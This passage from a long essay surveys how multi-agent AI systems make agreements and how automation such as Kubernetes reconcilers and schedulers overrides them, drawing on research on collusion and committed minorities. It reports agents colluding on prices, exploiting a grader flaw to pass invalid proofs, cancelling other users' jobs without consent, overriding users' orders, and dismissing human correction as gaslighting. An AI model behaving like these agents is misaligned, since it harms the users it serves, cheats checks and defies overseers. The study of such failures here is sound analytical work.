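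Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust. But it would not protect a two-hour agreement, because a reconciler reads the current value just before it restores the old one, so its write would pass the check.

The agents still avoided difficult tasks, and Cursor eventually gave them separate roles. Planners created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with one another. Hundreds of workers could then add code to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor also dropped an "integrator" role meant to resolve conflicts, because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed. Designers can avoid some overrides by giving agents less to negotiate. That is easier when all the agents work for one company on one project,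 because agents that serve different users would first have to agree on whose planner to obey.

### An owner for each setting

Kubernetes can record who is responsible for each field, meaning each individual setting of an object. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* defines a field's manager as the program or person that last set its value and expects it to stay the same. Suppose a reconciler manages a timeout of 30 minutes and the agents have agreed on 60:

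1. An agent sends an "apply" request containing its name and the new value.
2. The server finds that the field has a different value and another manager. It rejects the request and reports which field is in dispute and who manages it.
3. The agent chooses what to do. It can force the change and become the sole manager, leave the field out of its request, or accept 30 minutes and become a joint manager.

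The agent therefore finds out about the clash before it overwrites anything. If the agent forces the change, the reconciler gets the same kind of rejection the next time it applies its own value, and its designers have to decide how it responds. For each disputed field, the deployment tool Kluctl either yields or forces its value, and it warns when it yields (Kubernetes, 2022). An operator could similarly let a reconciler yield on timeouts but force its security settings.

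Strimzi's developers chose to have it enforce every setting it manages. Strimzi first applies its values without force. If another program has changed one of them, it logs the conflict and forces its own value back. In a January 2026 demonstration, a second program added its own note and overwrote one that Strimzi managed. Strimzi restored its note and left the other alone. This approach would have ended the dispute with Kyverno, but it would not protect an agreement to change a value that the reconciler manages.

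Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers, its term for programs such as reconcilers, always force their values on objects they manage, because a controller may be unable to resolve a conflict. A reconciler that followed this advice would overwrite the agents' timeout the next time it applied its own. A log like Strimzi's, which records the disputed field and the other program, would still give the agents less reason to blame a peer.

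Also, ownership protects a field only against programs that use "apply". An ordinary update never fails because of a conflict. It changes the value and makes the sender the new manager. A bot written before the feature existed would probably send ordinary updates, so it could override an agreement without warning.

The system is more useful when both sides want to hand a setting over. Suppose a user has asked for three copies of a web server and then turns on an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of copies to match demand. If the user deletes the number from their file before the autoscaler has set it, Kubernetes resets it to the default of one and the site loses two-thirds of its capacity. The Kubernetes documentation recommends leaving the number in place until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has taken over. Agents could hand a setting back to a reconciler in a similar way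 when an agreement ends. They would set the timeout back to 30 minutes, share ownership of the field with the reconciler, and then give up their own claim to it.

### Telling a reconciler to leave something alone

Operators can also tell some reconcilers to stop. Argo CD offers several ways to do this, described in Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile*, Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* and Argo CD's *Sync Windows*:

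| Setting | What it stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Skip reconcile | All processing of one application | Someone removes the setting |
| Ignore a field | Comparison of that field with Git | Someone removes the rule |
| Ignore a manager | Comparison of every field that a named program manages | Someone removes the rule |
| Deny window | Syncs of the chosen applications | The window closes until its next scheduled start |

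Skipping an application is the least selective option. Argo CD's documentation labels the feature experimental and generally advises against using it as a pause, even during disaster recovery.

Ignoring a field suits the two-hour agreement better, because the tool keeps managing everything else. But according to an older version of Argo CD's documentation, the rule by default affects only the comparison that determines whether the application matches Git. When something else triggers a sync, the tool applies the full stored description, including the old timeout. The agents' value could last an hour and then be overwritten because a colleague changed an unrelated setting. To prevent this, the operator has to turn on another option that applies the rule during syncs too.

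A deny window closes by itself, but it covers at least a whole application, so even an urgent fix would have to wait unless the operator had allowed manual syncs. The schedule also uses cron format, which has no field for the year, so a window that agents set for 2 p.m. on 5 December will open again every year until they delete it.

### Translating for software nobody wants to rewrite

Older programs often have no such settings. *Software Agents* (Genesereth and Ketchpel, 1994) addresses the wider problem that programs written at different times and in different languages cannot easily work together. It discusses having programs exchange messages in a common language, in which a message means the same thing to every recipient. An older program cannot process these messages, but a separate program placed between it and the agents can translate them.

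Capretz and Hryb describe a prototype called DWrap in *Software Integration Using a Dynamic Wrapper Agent*. They connected it to Air Gourmet, an older system that matches airline passengers' dietary needs with their flights. An agent sends DWrap a request and the location of the old system. DWrap looks up how to translate the request, queries Air Gourmet, and returns the result. It can choose which request to handle first and serve several agents at once, whereas a simple converter answers each request in turn.

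DWrap translates agents' queries to an old system, but this would not stop a legacy bot that acts without receiving a query. Suppose a script deletes old files from a shared folder every night, and the agents have agreed to keep some of them until Friday. To protect those files, a wrapper would have to control the script itself, for example by replacing its scheduled task with a program that looks up the agreement, moves the protected files elsewhere, and then starts the script.

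Whoever writes a wrapper also needs correct information about the software it wraps. Capretz and Hryb assume a description of the old system's interface is available. If the person who wrote the nightly script has left, someone may first have to work out which folders it touches.

### A contract that software can check

These techniques record an agreement as a lease, a field or a pause. Chugh and colleagues propose recording more of it. Their social harness is software that sits between an agent and the other agents it deals with, and it has five layers:

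1. The identity layer signs each message, so that recipients can verify which agent sent it and whom that agent represents.
2. The communication layer delivers group messages reliably and in order. It can also make agents take turns when a step would be hard to undo.
3. A personal firewall checks messages before the agent acts on them.
4. The shared-norms layer sets out who may speak next and about what. For important tasks, the agents adopt a contract, a formal protocol that software can analyse for flaws.
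5. The institutional layer keeps signed records of conversations, so that someone can investigate misconduct and restrict an agent's access.

Suppose seven teaching assistants are arranging a staff meeting with a professor. Under their contract, the meeting goes ahead if five can attend, and only the professor may postpone it. One assistant's agent asks everyone to wait until next week. Each recipient's firewall checks the format of the message, and a language model isolated from the agent's other work checks its meaning. The sender has no authority to postpone the meeting, so the others can disregard the request.

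In the experiments, agents had no such contract. When the researchers had one agent keep making excuses, the others often failed to hold the meeting in the requested week, partly because nobody had told them how many participants were enough.

Chugh and colleagues have not tested the harness itself. Their closest experiment used group messages that reached everyone in the same order, which covers part of the communication layer. With five assistants and every agent running on GPT-5.4, switching from one-to-one messages in a shared context to group messages cut the average number of messages from 237 to 10. The success rate rose from 50% to 60%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, messages fell from 204 to 46, but the success rate also fell, from 90% to 80%. Each percentage comes from only ten runs, so each difference is a single run. Group messaging clearly reduced the number of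 messages, but there is little sign that it helped the agents agree.

The researchers leave open who should write the contracts and what happens when one is incomplete. The harness could be slow, because agents would have to wait their turn and a model would check every message. The proposal also doesn't connect contracts to schedulers or reconcilers. Designers could connect them, because a program can read a value and an end time from a formal contract far more reliably than from a chat.

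### What gets lost in a number

Many norms are hard to put in this form. Suppose agents agree to "be considerate with the test server". Before a scheduler can apply this, somebody has to turn it into limits, such as two jobs per agent and ten minutes per job. The scheduler would refuse a twelve-minute job at 3 a.m. when nobody else was using the server, but allow two nine-minute jobs while another agent was trying to finish an urgent repair. Under the original vague rule, the agents might have judged both cases correctly.

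Some agreements in SCARCE would also have been hard to record. One agent referred to "a standing reciprocity agreement between the two of us", but the scheduler's form had no field for a favour owed in a later round. Kumar and colleagues also observed agents reopening a settled order when a slot proved unworkable. A program that enforces agreements automatically would need a way to record such changes.

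Supporters can reply that the automation needs only the part of an agreement it would otherwise break. The reconciler needs the 60-minute timeout and its four o'clock end time, but not the reasons or favours behind the deal. The agents can keep the rest as an ordinary norm. This works well for a setting with a clear value and end time. It helps less with a norm like considerateness, because the scheduler decides who gets the server and so affects nearly everything the norm covers.

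Designers could instead have a language model interpret agreements for the scheduler, as the harness's firewall uses one to interpret messages. The scheduler could then take account of vaguer norms, but agents might also persuade the model to interpret agreements in their favour. The rules would also be less predictable for operators.

### Who may set the pause

Pausing automation is a way of controlling it, so someone has to decide who may do so. In Argo CD, an operator sets deny windows by editing the settings of a project, which is a group of applications. According to Cattage's *SyncWindow*, permission to edit those settings is close to full administrator rights, so teams that share an installation cannot freely set their own windows. Cattage, an add-on for such teams, lets each team create windows in its own area and copies them into that team's project settings.

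An operator could give agents the same limited power, letting them pause the reconciler for their own applications without gaining control of anyone else's. However, Cattage merges all of a team's sync windows, and in Argo CD a deny window always overrides one that allows syncs. A single agent could therefore block syncs for the whole team, whatever the others had agreed, unless the operator required several agents to approve each window.

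The software also needs a way to check who agreed to a change. In Kubernetes, a program using "apply" supplies its own manager name. The operator might tell Argo CD to ignore every field managed by "agreed-settings", a name the agents use only for changes they have voted on. But any agent with permission to change those settings could use the name for a change nobody else had accepted. Signed identities, as in the harness, would show which agent made the change, but the software would also need proof of the vote.

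Somebody also has to decide which settings agents can lease, for how long, and whether a reconciler may restore its own value in an emergency. If the operator limits leases to two hours and the agents agree on four, the automation will override their agreement for the last two hours. In that case the override results from a limit that a person chose, and the agents will have to persuade that person to change it.

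## Whether the agents' agreements deserve deference

A reconciler that honours leases will protect whatever the agents record in them. That is useful if they have agreed to leave a timeout alone during a test, but harmful if they have agreed to keep a price high. The four views divide on this point. An override that breaks a harmful agreement may protect somebody.

An agreement can be good for the agents' tasks, for the users they act for, or for people outside the group, and these can conflict. In one scenario from Paliskara and colleagues, four people each want a change merged into Jinja, a software library, before a release freeze in 105 minutes. Testing all four would take 130 minutes on the only machine that can do it. One change closes a security hole, one fixes a fault that is holding up two customer launches, one prevents corrupted files, and one adds a formatting option for a tutorial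 due later in the month. The best plan drops the formatting option. Agreeing to this gets the most valuable work done and protects people who run the software, but one agent has to give up what its user asked for.

How an agent gives something up also matters to its user. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents that schedule meetings and buy products, measures both the value an agent obtains for its user and the quality of its process. An agent that asks its user before dropping the formatting option does better on process than one that drops it without asking, even if the release turns out the same.

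### Sellers that stopped competing

The clearest case of an agreement that outsiders would want to break comes from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, an economic model in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Every agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, each seller should undercut any rival that charges more than cost, until almost no margin is left.

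Given a private channel, the agents colluded. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The wholesale cost was 10 per item, so if five sellers held the price at 13 and sold 100 items between them, buyers would pay 300 more than under full competition, and each seller would gain 60. The agreement would benefit the sellers' users, at least until a competition authority found out, at the expense of buyers who had no part in it.

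The researchers also removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit deal, because competing sellers with the same costs should also end up at the same price. The post does not give the prices they reached. If prices stayed high, software that closed the private channel would have overridden the agreement without helping the buyers. An operator might do better to hide each seller's price from the others until a sale closes.

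Agents can also settle on conduct that hurts them. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The sellers' coordination hurt their customers. Paliskara and colleagues, however, compared agents that each served a different user with a single agent that served everyone, and mostly found that the separate agents coordinated too little. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models.

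In the first of the four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The second was a merge queue like the one in the Jinja example. The third was a fully booked clinic where each of 17 to 52 callers had an agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to take a routine patient's appointment and rebook that patient. The table shows results for the two Claude models, as percentages of the best achievable value for the budget and the queue. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

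| Environment | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

Many agents on the larger computing teams did nothing. On teams of 4, an average of 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. On teams of 16, the averages were 10% and 25%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. An agreement to share equally can cause this. If three jobs each need 60 units and the budget is 100, equal shares of about 33 finish none. Giving one job priority would finish that job.

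In the clinic, the size of the gap depended on the model and on whether a patient's urgent details arrived in one call or over several:

| Model | One call: one agent | One call: team | Several calls: one agent | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
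| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Messaging did not always help. In the computing environment, teams finished almost nothing without it, with Opus 5 reaching 7% of the best value and Sonnet 5 reaching 2%. But in the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes and a calendar, four of the five models did at least as well without messages. In directly comparable runs, Opus 5 succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. A good shared record may sometimes serve users better than more negotiation.

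These results are for teams, and a team may do badly because it never agreed on anything. Paliskara and colleagues came closest to testing agreements in the merge queue, where they gave some teams a written charter with instructions to settle on an order early and rank changes by their value per minute of testing. In the hardest scenario, the charter raised the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 81%, just above the single agent's 79%. The Sonnet 5 team's score rose only from 55% to 58%.

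Telling the agents the release manager's priorities helped much more. In a handful of runs, Opus 5 teams that knew the manager's priority order reached 97%. Sonnet 5 teams reached 67% with the order alone and 95% when the researchers also told them to drop the last change. So the agents could carry out a good plan but were poor at judging which changes mattered most. This fits an arrangement where people set the priorities and agents settle the details.

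### Cancelled jobs and changed orders

In the computing environment, agents could cancel or shrink one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did it. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A takeover can free part of the budget for a more valuable job, but a user may find that another person's agent has cancelled their work.

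Suppose the agents had agreed to leave one another's jobs alone. That norm would protect individual users, though it might reduce the total value of the results. A scheduler that cancelled low-value jobs to make room for more valuable ones would override the norm. Whether this counted as a loss would depend on whether the operator had promised users a fair share or the most valuable results overall.

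The group orders had a similar problem without the compensating benefit. In 72% of runs with Opus 5 teams, at least one agent changed the shared order or booking against another user's request, for example by removing a dish that person wanted. The figure was 74% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.6-sol and 77% for GPT-5.6-terra. Paliskara and colleagues show that a final order may include choices that somebody's agent never accepted, even if nobody objects at checkout. They do not establish that these edits caused the teams' poorer results.

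Agents working towards a common goal can do better at a task than a single agent and still behave worse towards other people. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in simulated consulting and software firms, even though each agent's model had been through alignment training. An operator who judges agreements only by how much work gets done could therefore protect some that lead agents to treat people worse.

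### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

It can also be hard to tell what a group has agreed on. In the Google DeepMind simulation by Paglieri and colleagues, 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 math problems. According to Import AI, the agents were told that their proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit. They had a public bulletin board, private messages, and a shared library that automatically published every accepted proof.

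After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that made the automatic grader accept invalid proofs. The trick spread through the library and later through private messages, and over the next 27 minutes the agents used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that hesitated first. Another 24% refused and objected, and the remaining 62% never noticed the flaw. Most agents therefore took no position on cheating, and more opposed it than practised it, but someone who saw only the accepted proofs might have concluded that the group had adopted it as a norm.

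When the automated grader accepted a false proof, the problem disappeared from the pool, so an honest agent still working on a real proof lost its chance to submit one. Some agents saw false proofs pass and decided that the warning about cheating was a bluff. This comes close to an override, although the rule the honest agents were defending came from their instructions, not from an agreement among themselves.

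One objector stopped proving theorems until integrity was restored, another protested on the public board, and several sent the organisers technical proposals for fixing the flaw. Nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library, or penalise a cheat. The researchers saw the beginnings of self-governance in these efforts but concluded that they were not enough without supporting institutions. In this case a minority held the norm worth protecting, so an operator who deferred to what most of the group was doing would have missed it.

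### A constitution that kept growing

Some agreements do little direct harm but waste a lot of time. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents spent more time debating the process than making policy, and they kept adding to the text even after warning one another about getting bogged down.

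At 250 words a minute, a person could read the original constitution in under a minute, but the final version would take about 40 minutes. If agents asked an engineer to change a timeout because their constitution required it, the engineer would have to find the relevant passage and check that no later clause contradicted it.

Even a short constitution is of limited use if the agents do not represent the people they act for. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a simulated legislature in a Stanford class, where each of thirty students had an agent. One agent sold its vote on every proposal. Another voted against its student's preferences on every issue and would not explain why. These are anecdotes from one class, but in both cases the student had an agent in the legislature and no real say in its decisions.

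How agents reach an agreement may also matter. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) gave the agents in a simulated society deep fears, hidden agendas and points at which they would abandon their principles. It found that a charter combined with mediated deliberation helped keep their conduct aligned. Hall's agents also had a charter, so a charter alone is evidently not enough.

### Agreements that helped

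Other evidence favours the agents. In SCARCE, some agents kept promises when breaking them would have won a better slot. The agents also often let the shortest job go first, which tends to reduce waiting. Kumar and colleagues found this rule in 14% to 50% of negotiation rounds, depending on the model. If one worker needs 60 seconds and another needs 240, the average wait is 30 seconds when the shorter job runs first and 120 seconds when the longer one does. But a long job may keep losing its place if new short ones continue to arrive.

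Taking turns is harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues liken two workers alternating in first place to bid rotation, in which companies that should be competing for contracts agree whose turn it is to win. The two arrangements have the same form, but bid rotation makes the customer pay more. The credits in SCARCE had no use outside the auction, so two workers that stopped outbidding each other took no money from anyone. They could do harm only by pushing a third worker further back in the queue, which would not happen if they alternated only between places they would have won anyway.

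Coordination can also benefit people outside the group. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, gave them a forum and told them to review one another's findings. The agents, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the areas that the separate agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, the coordinated agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw. A scheduler that kept reassigning them at random would have broken up this useful division of labour.

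### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

A unanimous agreement may not be more trustworthy than a narrow one. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the better one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

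Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time over 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Agents in the groups either failed to mention what only they had been told or gave way once the others seemed to agree. Agents on a server could make the same mistake when changing a timeout if only one of them knew that a monthly job depended on the old value.

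A group can also hold on to a mistake after a person corrects it. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village once imagined a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them that it did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting its "collective experience over official pronouncements". The agents' logs proved that they had searched for the document, but not that it had ever existed.

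### Which agreements to protect

Since agents make both good and bad agreements, a general policy of deferring to them or overriding them will often be wrong. No experiment has tested how to tell the two apart. Analysis of the cases suggests three features to look for: whether the agreement represents the users it affects, whether other people can see it, and whether somebody can easily reverse it.

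Representation is the most important of these because it distinguishes the price floors, which the buyers had no part in setting, from the alternating slots. But it is not enough for everyone to have an agent. The agents that lost the performance contest on Anthropic's server all had users, and they gave up those users' instructions. An agent may also influence the view it is supposed to represent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of an agent interviewing a parent about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban if asked about children's mental health, and against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

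One safeguard is to let users confirm what their agents have arranged. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes 239 agents that acted for real residents for four weeks. Their tasks included looking for people who might want to meet. A matching service proposed 572 introductions, and 147 led to a conversation between the people involved. Residents could easily ignore a poor match.

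Visibility gives people who were left out a chance to object. But a visible agreement can still be unfair, as when the sellers matched prices on a public board. Visibility also helps only if someone has time to look. DeepMind's library was open to every agent, but most missed the cheating because it was over in 27 minutes. For a change to a shared server, a few-line agreement that reaches the affected users before it takes effect is more visible in practice than a 10,000-word constitution that anyone may read.

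Reversibility affects how sure an operator needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that an agreement is good, *G* the benefit of letting a good one stand, and *L* the harm from letting a bad one stand. Deferring to the agents is better on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a good agreement would save two hours of work and a bad one would waste 18, the operator should defer only when the agreement is more than 90% likely to be good. If somebody can detect and undo a bad agreement after it has wasted only two hours, the threshold falls to 50%. A two-hour change to a timeout may therefore deserve the benefit of the doubt, while an agreement to delete files that have no backup does not. The calculation treats everyone's hours as interchangeable, so it cannot justify an agreement that saves time for one user by ruining another's work.

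The agents' own word on these points is not enough. In the group orders, a Claude model acting as judge looked for claims about a person that went beyond what the speaker knew. It found at least one in 58% of runs with Opus 5 teams and 53% with Sonnet 5 teams, though Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human judgments. If an agent had to state in a lease request whether every affected user had agreed, it might say yes without having asked them. Software can refuse a lease that has no published text or end time, but to confirm consent it needs an answer from the users themselves.

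## How much unresponsive automation a norm can survive

An agreement worth protecting may not need protection. Operators can leave a few bots that ignore a norm alone if the norm survives them, but if one bot can erode it, somebody has to change either the bot or the norm. Researchers have studied a simplified version of this problem by asking how many members who never change their behaviour it takes to overturn a habit that the rest of a group shares. They call these members a committed minority. A legacy bot that keeps saving files under an old naming scheme after the agents have agreed on a new one would fit the description.

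### The naming game

Most of this research uses the naming game, in which players repeatedly meet in random pairs and try to pick the same word as their partner. Players earn points for a match and usually lose some for a mismatch. Nobody is rewarded for agreement across the whole group, but groups usually settle on a single word.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a version with two words, A and B. Each member knows A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker says one of its words to a random listener. If the listener already knows the word, both keep only that word. Otherwise, the listener adds it to the words it knows. The committed members start with A and everyone else starts with B.

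A bot that always says A therefore cannot convert anyone in a single exchange. A member that knew only B knows both words after hearing A, and it drops B only if a later exchange with A succeeds. If an exchange with B succeeds first, which is more likely while bots are rare, the member drops A and again knows only B.

Let *p* be the share of committed members, and let *a*, *b* and *m* be the shares of other members that know only A, only B, and both. In a very large group where anyone can meet anyone, these shares change as follows:

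d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *am* + 1.5*pm*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *bm* − *pb*

The *ab* terms cover meetings between members that know different words, after which the listener knows both. The *m*², *am* and *bm* terms cover members that know both words and settle on one. The last term in each equation is the effect of the bots. They teach A to members that know only B, at a rate of *pb*, and they lead members that know both to drop B, at a rate of 1.5*pm*.

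To find where the group settles, set both rates to zero and let *z* = *b* + *m*, the share that still knows B. The second equation then gives *b* = *z*². Substituting this into the first gives either *z* = 0, which means that B has disappeared, or

*p* = 2(1 − *z*)(*z*² + *z* − 1) / (1 + *z*).

The right-hand side peaks at about 0.098, when *z* is about 0.81. B can therefore survive if bots make up less than 9.8% of the group. Above that, the only steady state is the one without B. The change is abrupt, because just below the threshold about 65% of the group still knows only B.

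### Two bots or three among 24

In a group of 24, two bots are 8.3% of the members and three are 12.5%, so the threshold falls between them. In a very large group with 8.3% bots, the formula gives a steady state in which 78% of members know only the old word, 11% know both and 4% have switched completely. With 12.5%, everyone ends up with the bots' word.

A real group of 24 is less predictable. Xie and colleagues point out that any finite group eventually adopts the committed word, because a run of chance meetings can convert enough of its members. Below the threshold, the expected wait grows exponentially with group size, so a large group may keep its old word for a very long time. A group of 24 with two bots has much less protection. In smaller groups, a single bot can be enough to pass the threshold. If a bot replaced one of the five agents in SCARCE, it would make up 20% of the group.

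Even when a norm survives, some meetings still fail. Two bots and 22 agents can form 276 different pairs, and 44 of those match a bot with an agent, so about 16% of meetings will fail even if every agent always follows the norm.

### An experiment with people

People were harder to sway from a convention than the members of this model. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Partners tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had a convention, the researchers introduced a committed minority that pushed a different name.

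In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where it ranged from 25% to 31%, most participants switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one case a single extra member was enough for the minority to succeed. A later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes the committed members as computer bots, but Centola and colleagues call them confederates.

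Memory may explain much of the gap between 10% and 25%. An agent in Xie's model can abandon its word after two exchanges, whereas Centola and colleagues' participants behaved as though they were weighing their last 9 to 13 interactions. In Centola and colleagues' model, longer memories raise the threshold, but it stays well below half. If AI agents respond the same way, an operator who shortens their memory makes their norms easier to overturn, even without adding any bots. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure.

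### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with language models. In the main set-up, 24 agents running on the same model chose from ten letters. Each partner gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents could see their last five interactions, but the prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group.

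The experiments used the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups running on every model settled on a shared letter, all within 15 rounds except the Llama 2 groups. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first interaction repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

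Groups also developed preferences that their members did not have individually. Single agents showed no significant bias when first choosing between Q and M, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups settled on M in all 40 runs, and Claude groups did so in 26 of 40.

Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that fully agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to overturn the convention, based on counts from the preprint's supplement.

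| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups drifted from Q to M without any committed agents. Groups with fewer committed agents than the table shows stayed in a mixed state. For most of the models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the group abandoned it within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

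Three bots in a group of 24 would therefore not have overturned the Claude agents' convention within 30 rounds, but the same share was enough to overturn M among Llama 3 agents. The content of a norm matters as much as the number of bots. Suppose agents agree on an unusual way of naming files, but their model tends to use the common one. A single old script that uses the common scheme might be enough to bring it back, while the same script would make little difference to a norm that matched the model's tendency.

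### Do the agents just recognise the game?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may be reproducing research they encountered in training. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most could identify it as a coordination game and name the best move after a match, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

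In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that an agent following a memorised script would stick to the established letter, so a committed minority should fail to change it. Memorisation also does not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure. These are good reasons to think the agents were responding to what happened in the game, but they do not show that agents on a server, where nothing resembles a naming game, would respond the same way.

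A retest on other models found different thresholds. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran groups of 24 on twelve small open-weight models and tested eleven of them with committed minorities of 10% to 40%. The minorities overturned the convention at 20% in two models and only at 30% or more in five. Two models kept their convention at every share tested, and two never formed one.

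Bin Tareaf also found that some of the conventions formed without real negotiation. With five of the models, agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the agents in all five cases still converged on a shared name, but took longer. Such a norm depends partly on the agents being alike, so adding agents that run on another model could disrupt it even without bots.

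The threshold can also differ sharply with the direction of change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair of words for which 3% of a DeepSeek group could switch the group from one to the other, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. They also found that the threshold depends on group size and can vary substantially between runs in small groups. All these experiments used models far weaker than those that now run agents on shared servers, so none of the percentages is a safe limit for an operator.

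### Busy bots and well-connected bots

The standard naming game gives every member an equal chance of meeting every other, but automation often reaches more agents than an ordinary member would. A bot that replies in every channel, for example, influences more agents than one that tidies a single folder.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. The agents followed response patterns recorded from four models, including GPT-4o. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they had the most connections and 35% when they had the fewest.

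How often the unresponsive members communicate also matters. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models groups whose members differ in how often they communicate. A committed minority made up of the most active members could overturn the group's consensus at about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one. Scripts that run day and night may well be the most active members of a group. An operator who counts two bots among 24 accounts could therefore badly underestimate their influence, and a count of the messages each agent receives from them would be a better guide.

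### Bots that help a group

Although simple bots can weaken coordination, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis found in 2017 that bots with slightly random behaviour helped groups of people coordinate. This may be because an unexpected move can push a group out of an arrangement that works for only some of its members.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested a different kind of help, in which bots intervened in people's choice of partners. They had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a benefit that others share. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time, but with these bots it rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. The bots used only local information.

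This is a reason not to remove every simple program from an environment where agents negotiate. But the researchers designed these bots to improve cooperation, and the bots responded to what was happening around them. A legacy bot wasn't designed for that and doesn't respond to its surroundings, so it helps a norm only if its old instructions happen to fit. For example, a bot that already saves files under the agreed scheme acts as a committed member supporting the agents' norm.

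### One program with higher permissions

Centola and colleagues describe the committed minority in the naming game as having the same social power and resources as everyone else. The minority can succeed only if other members change their minds, so its share of the group matters.

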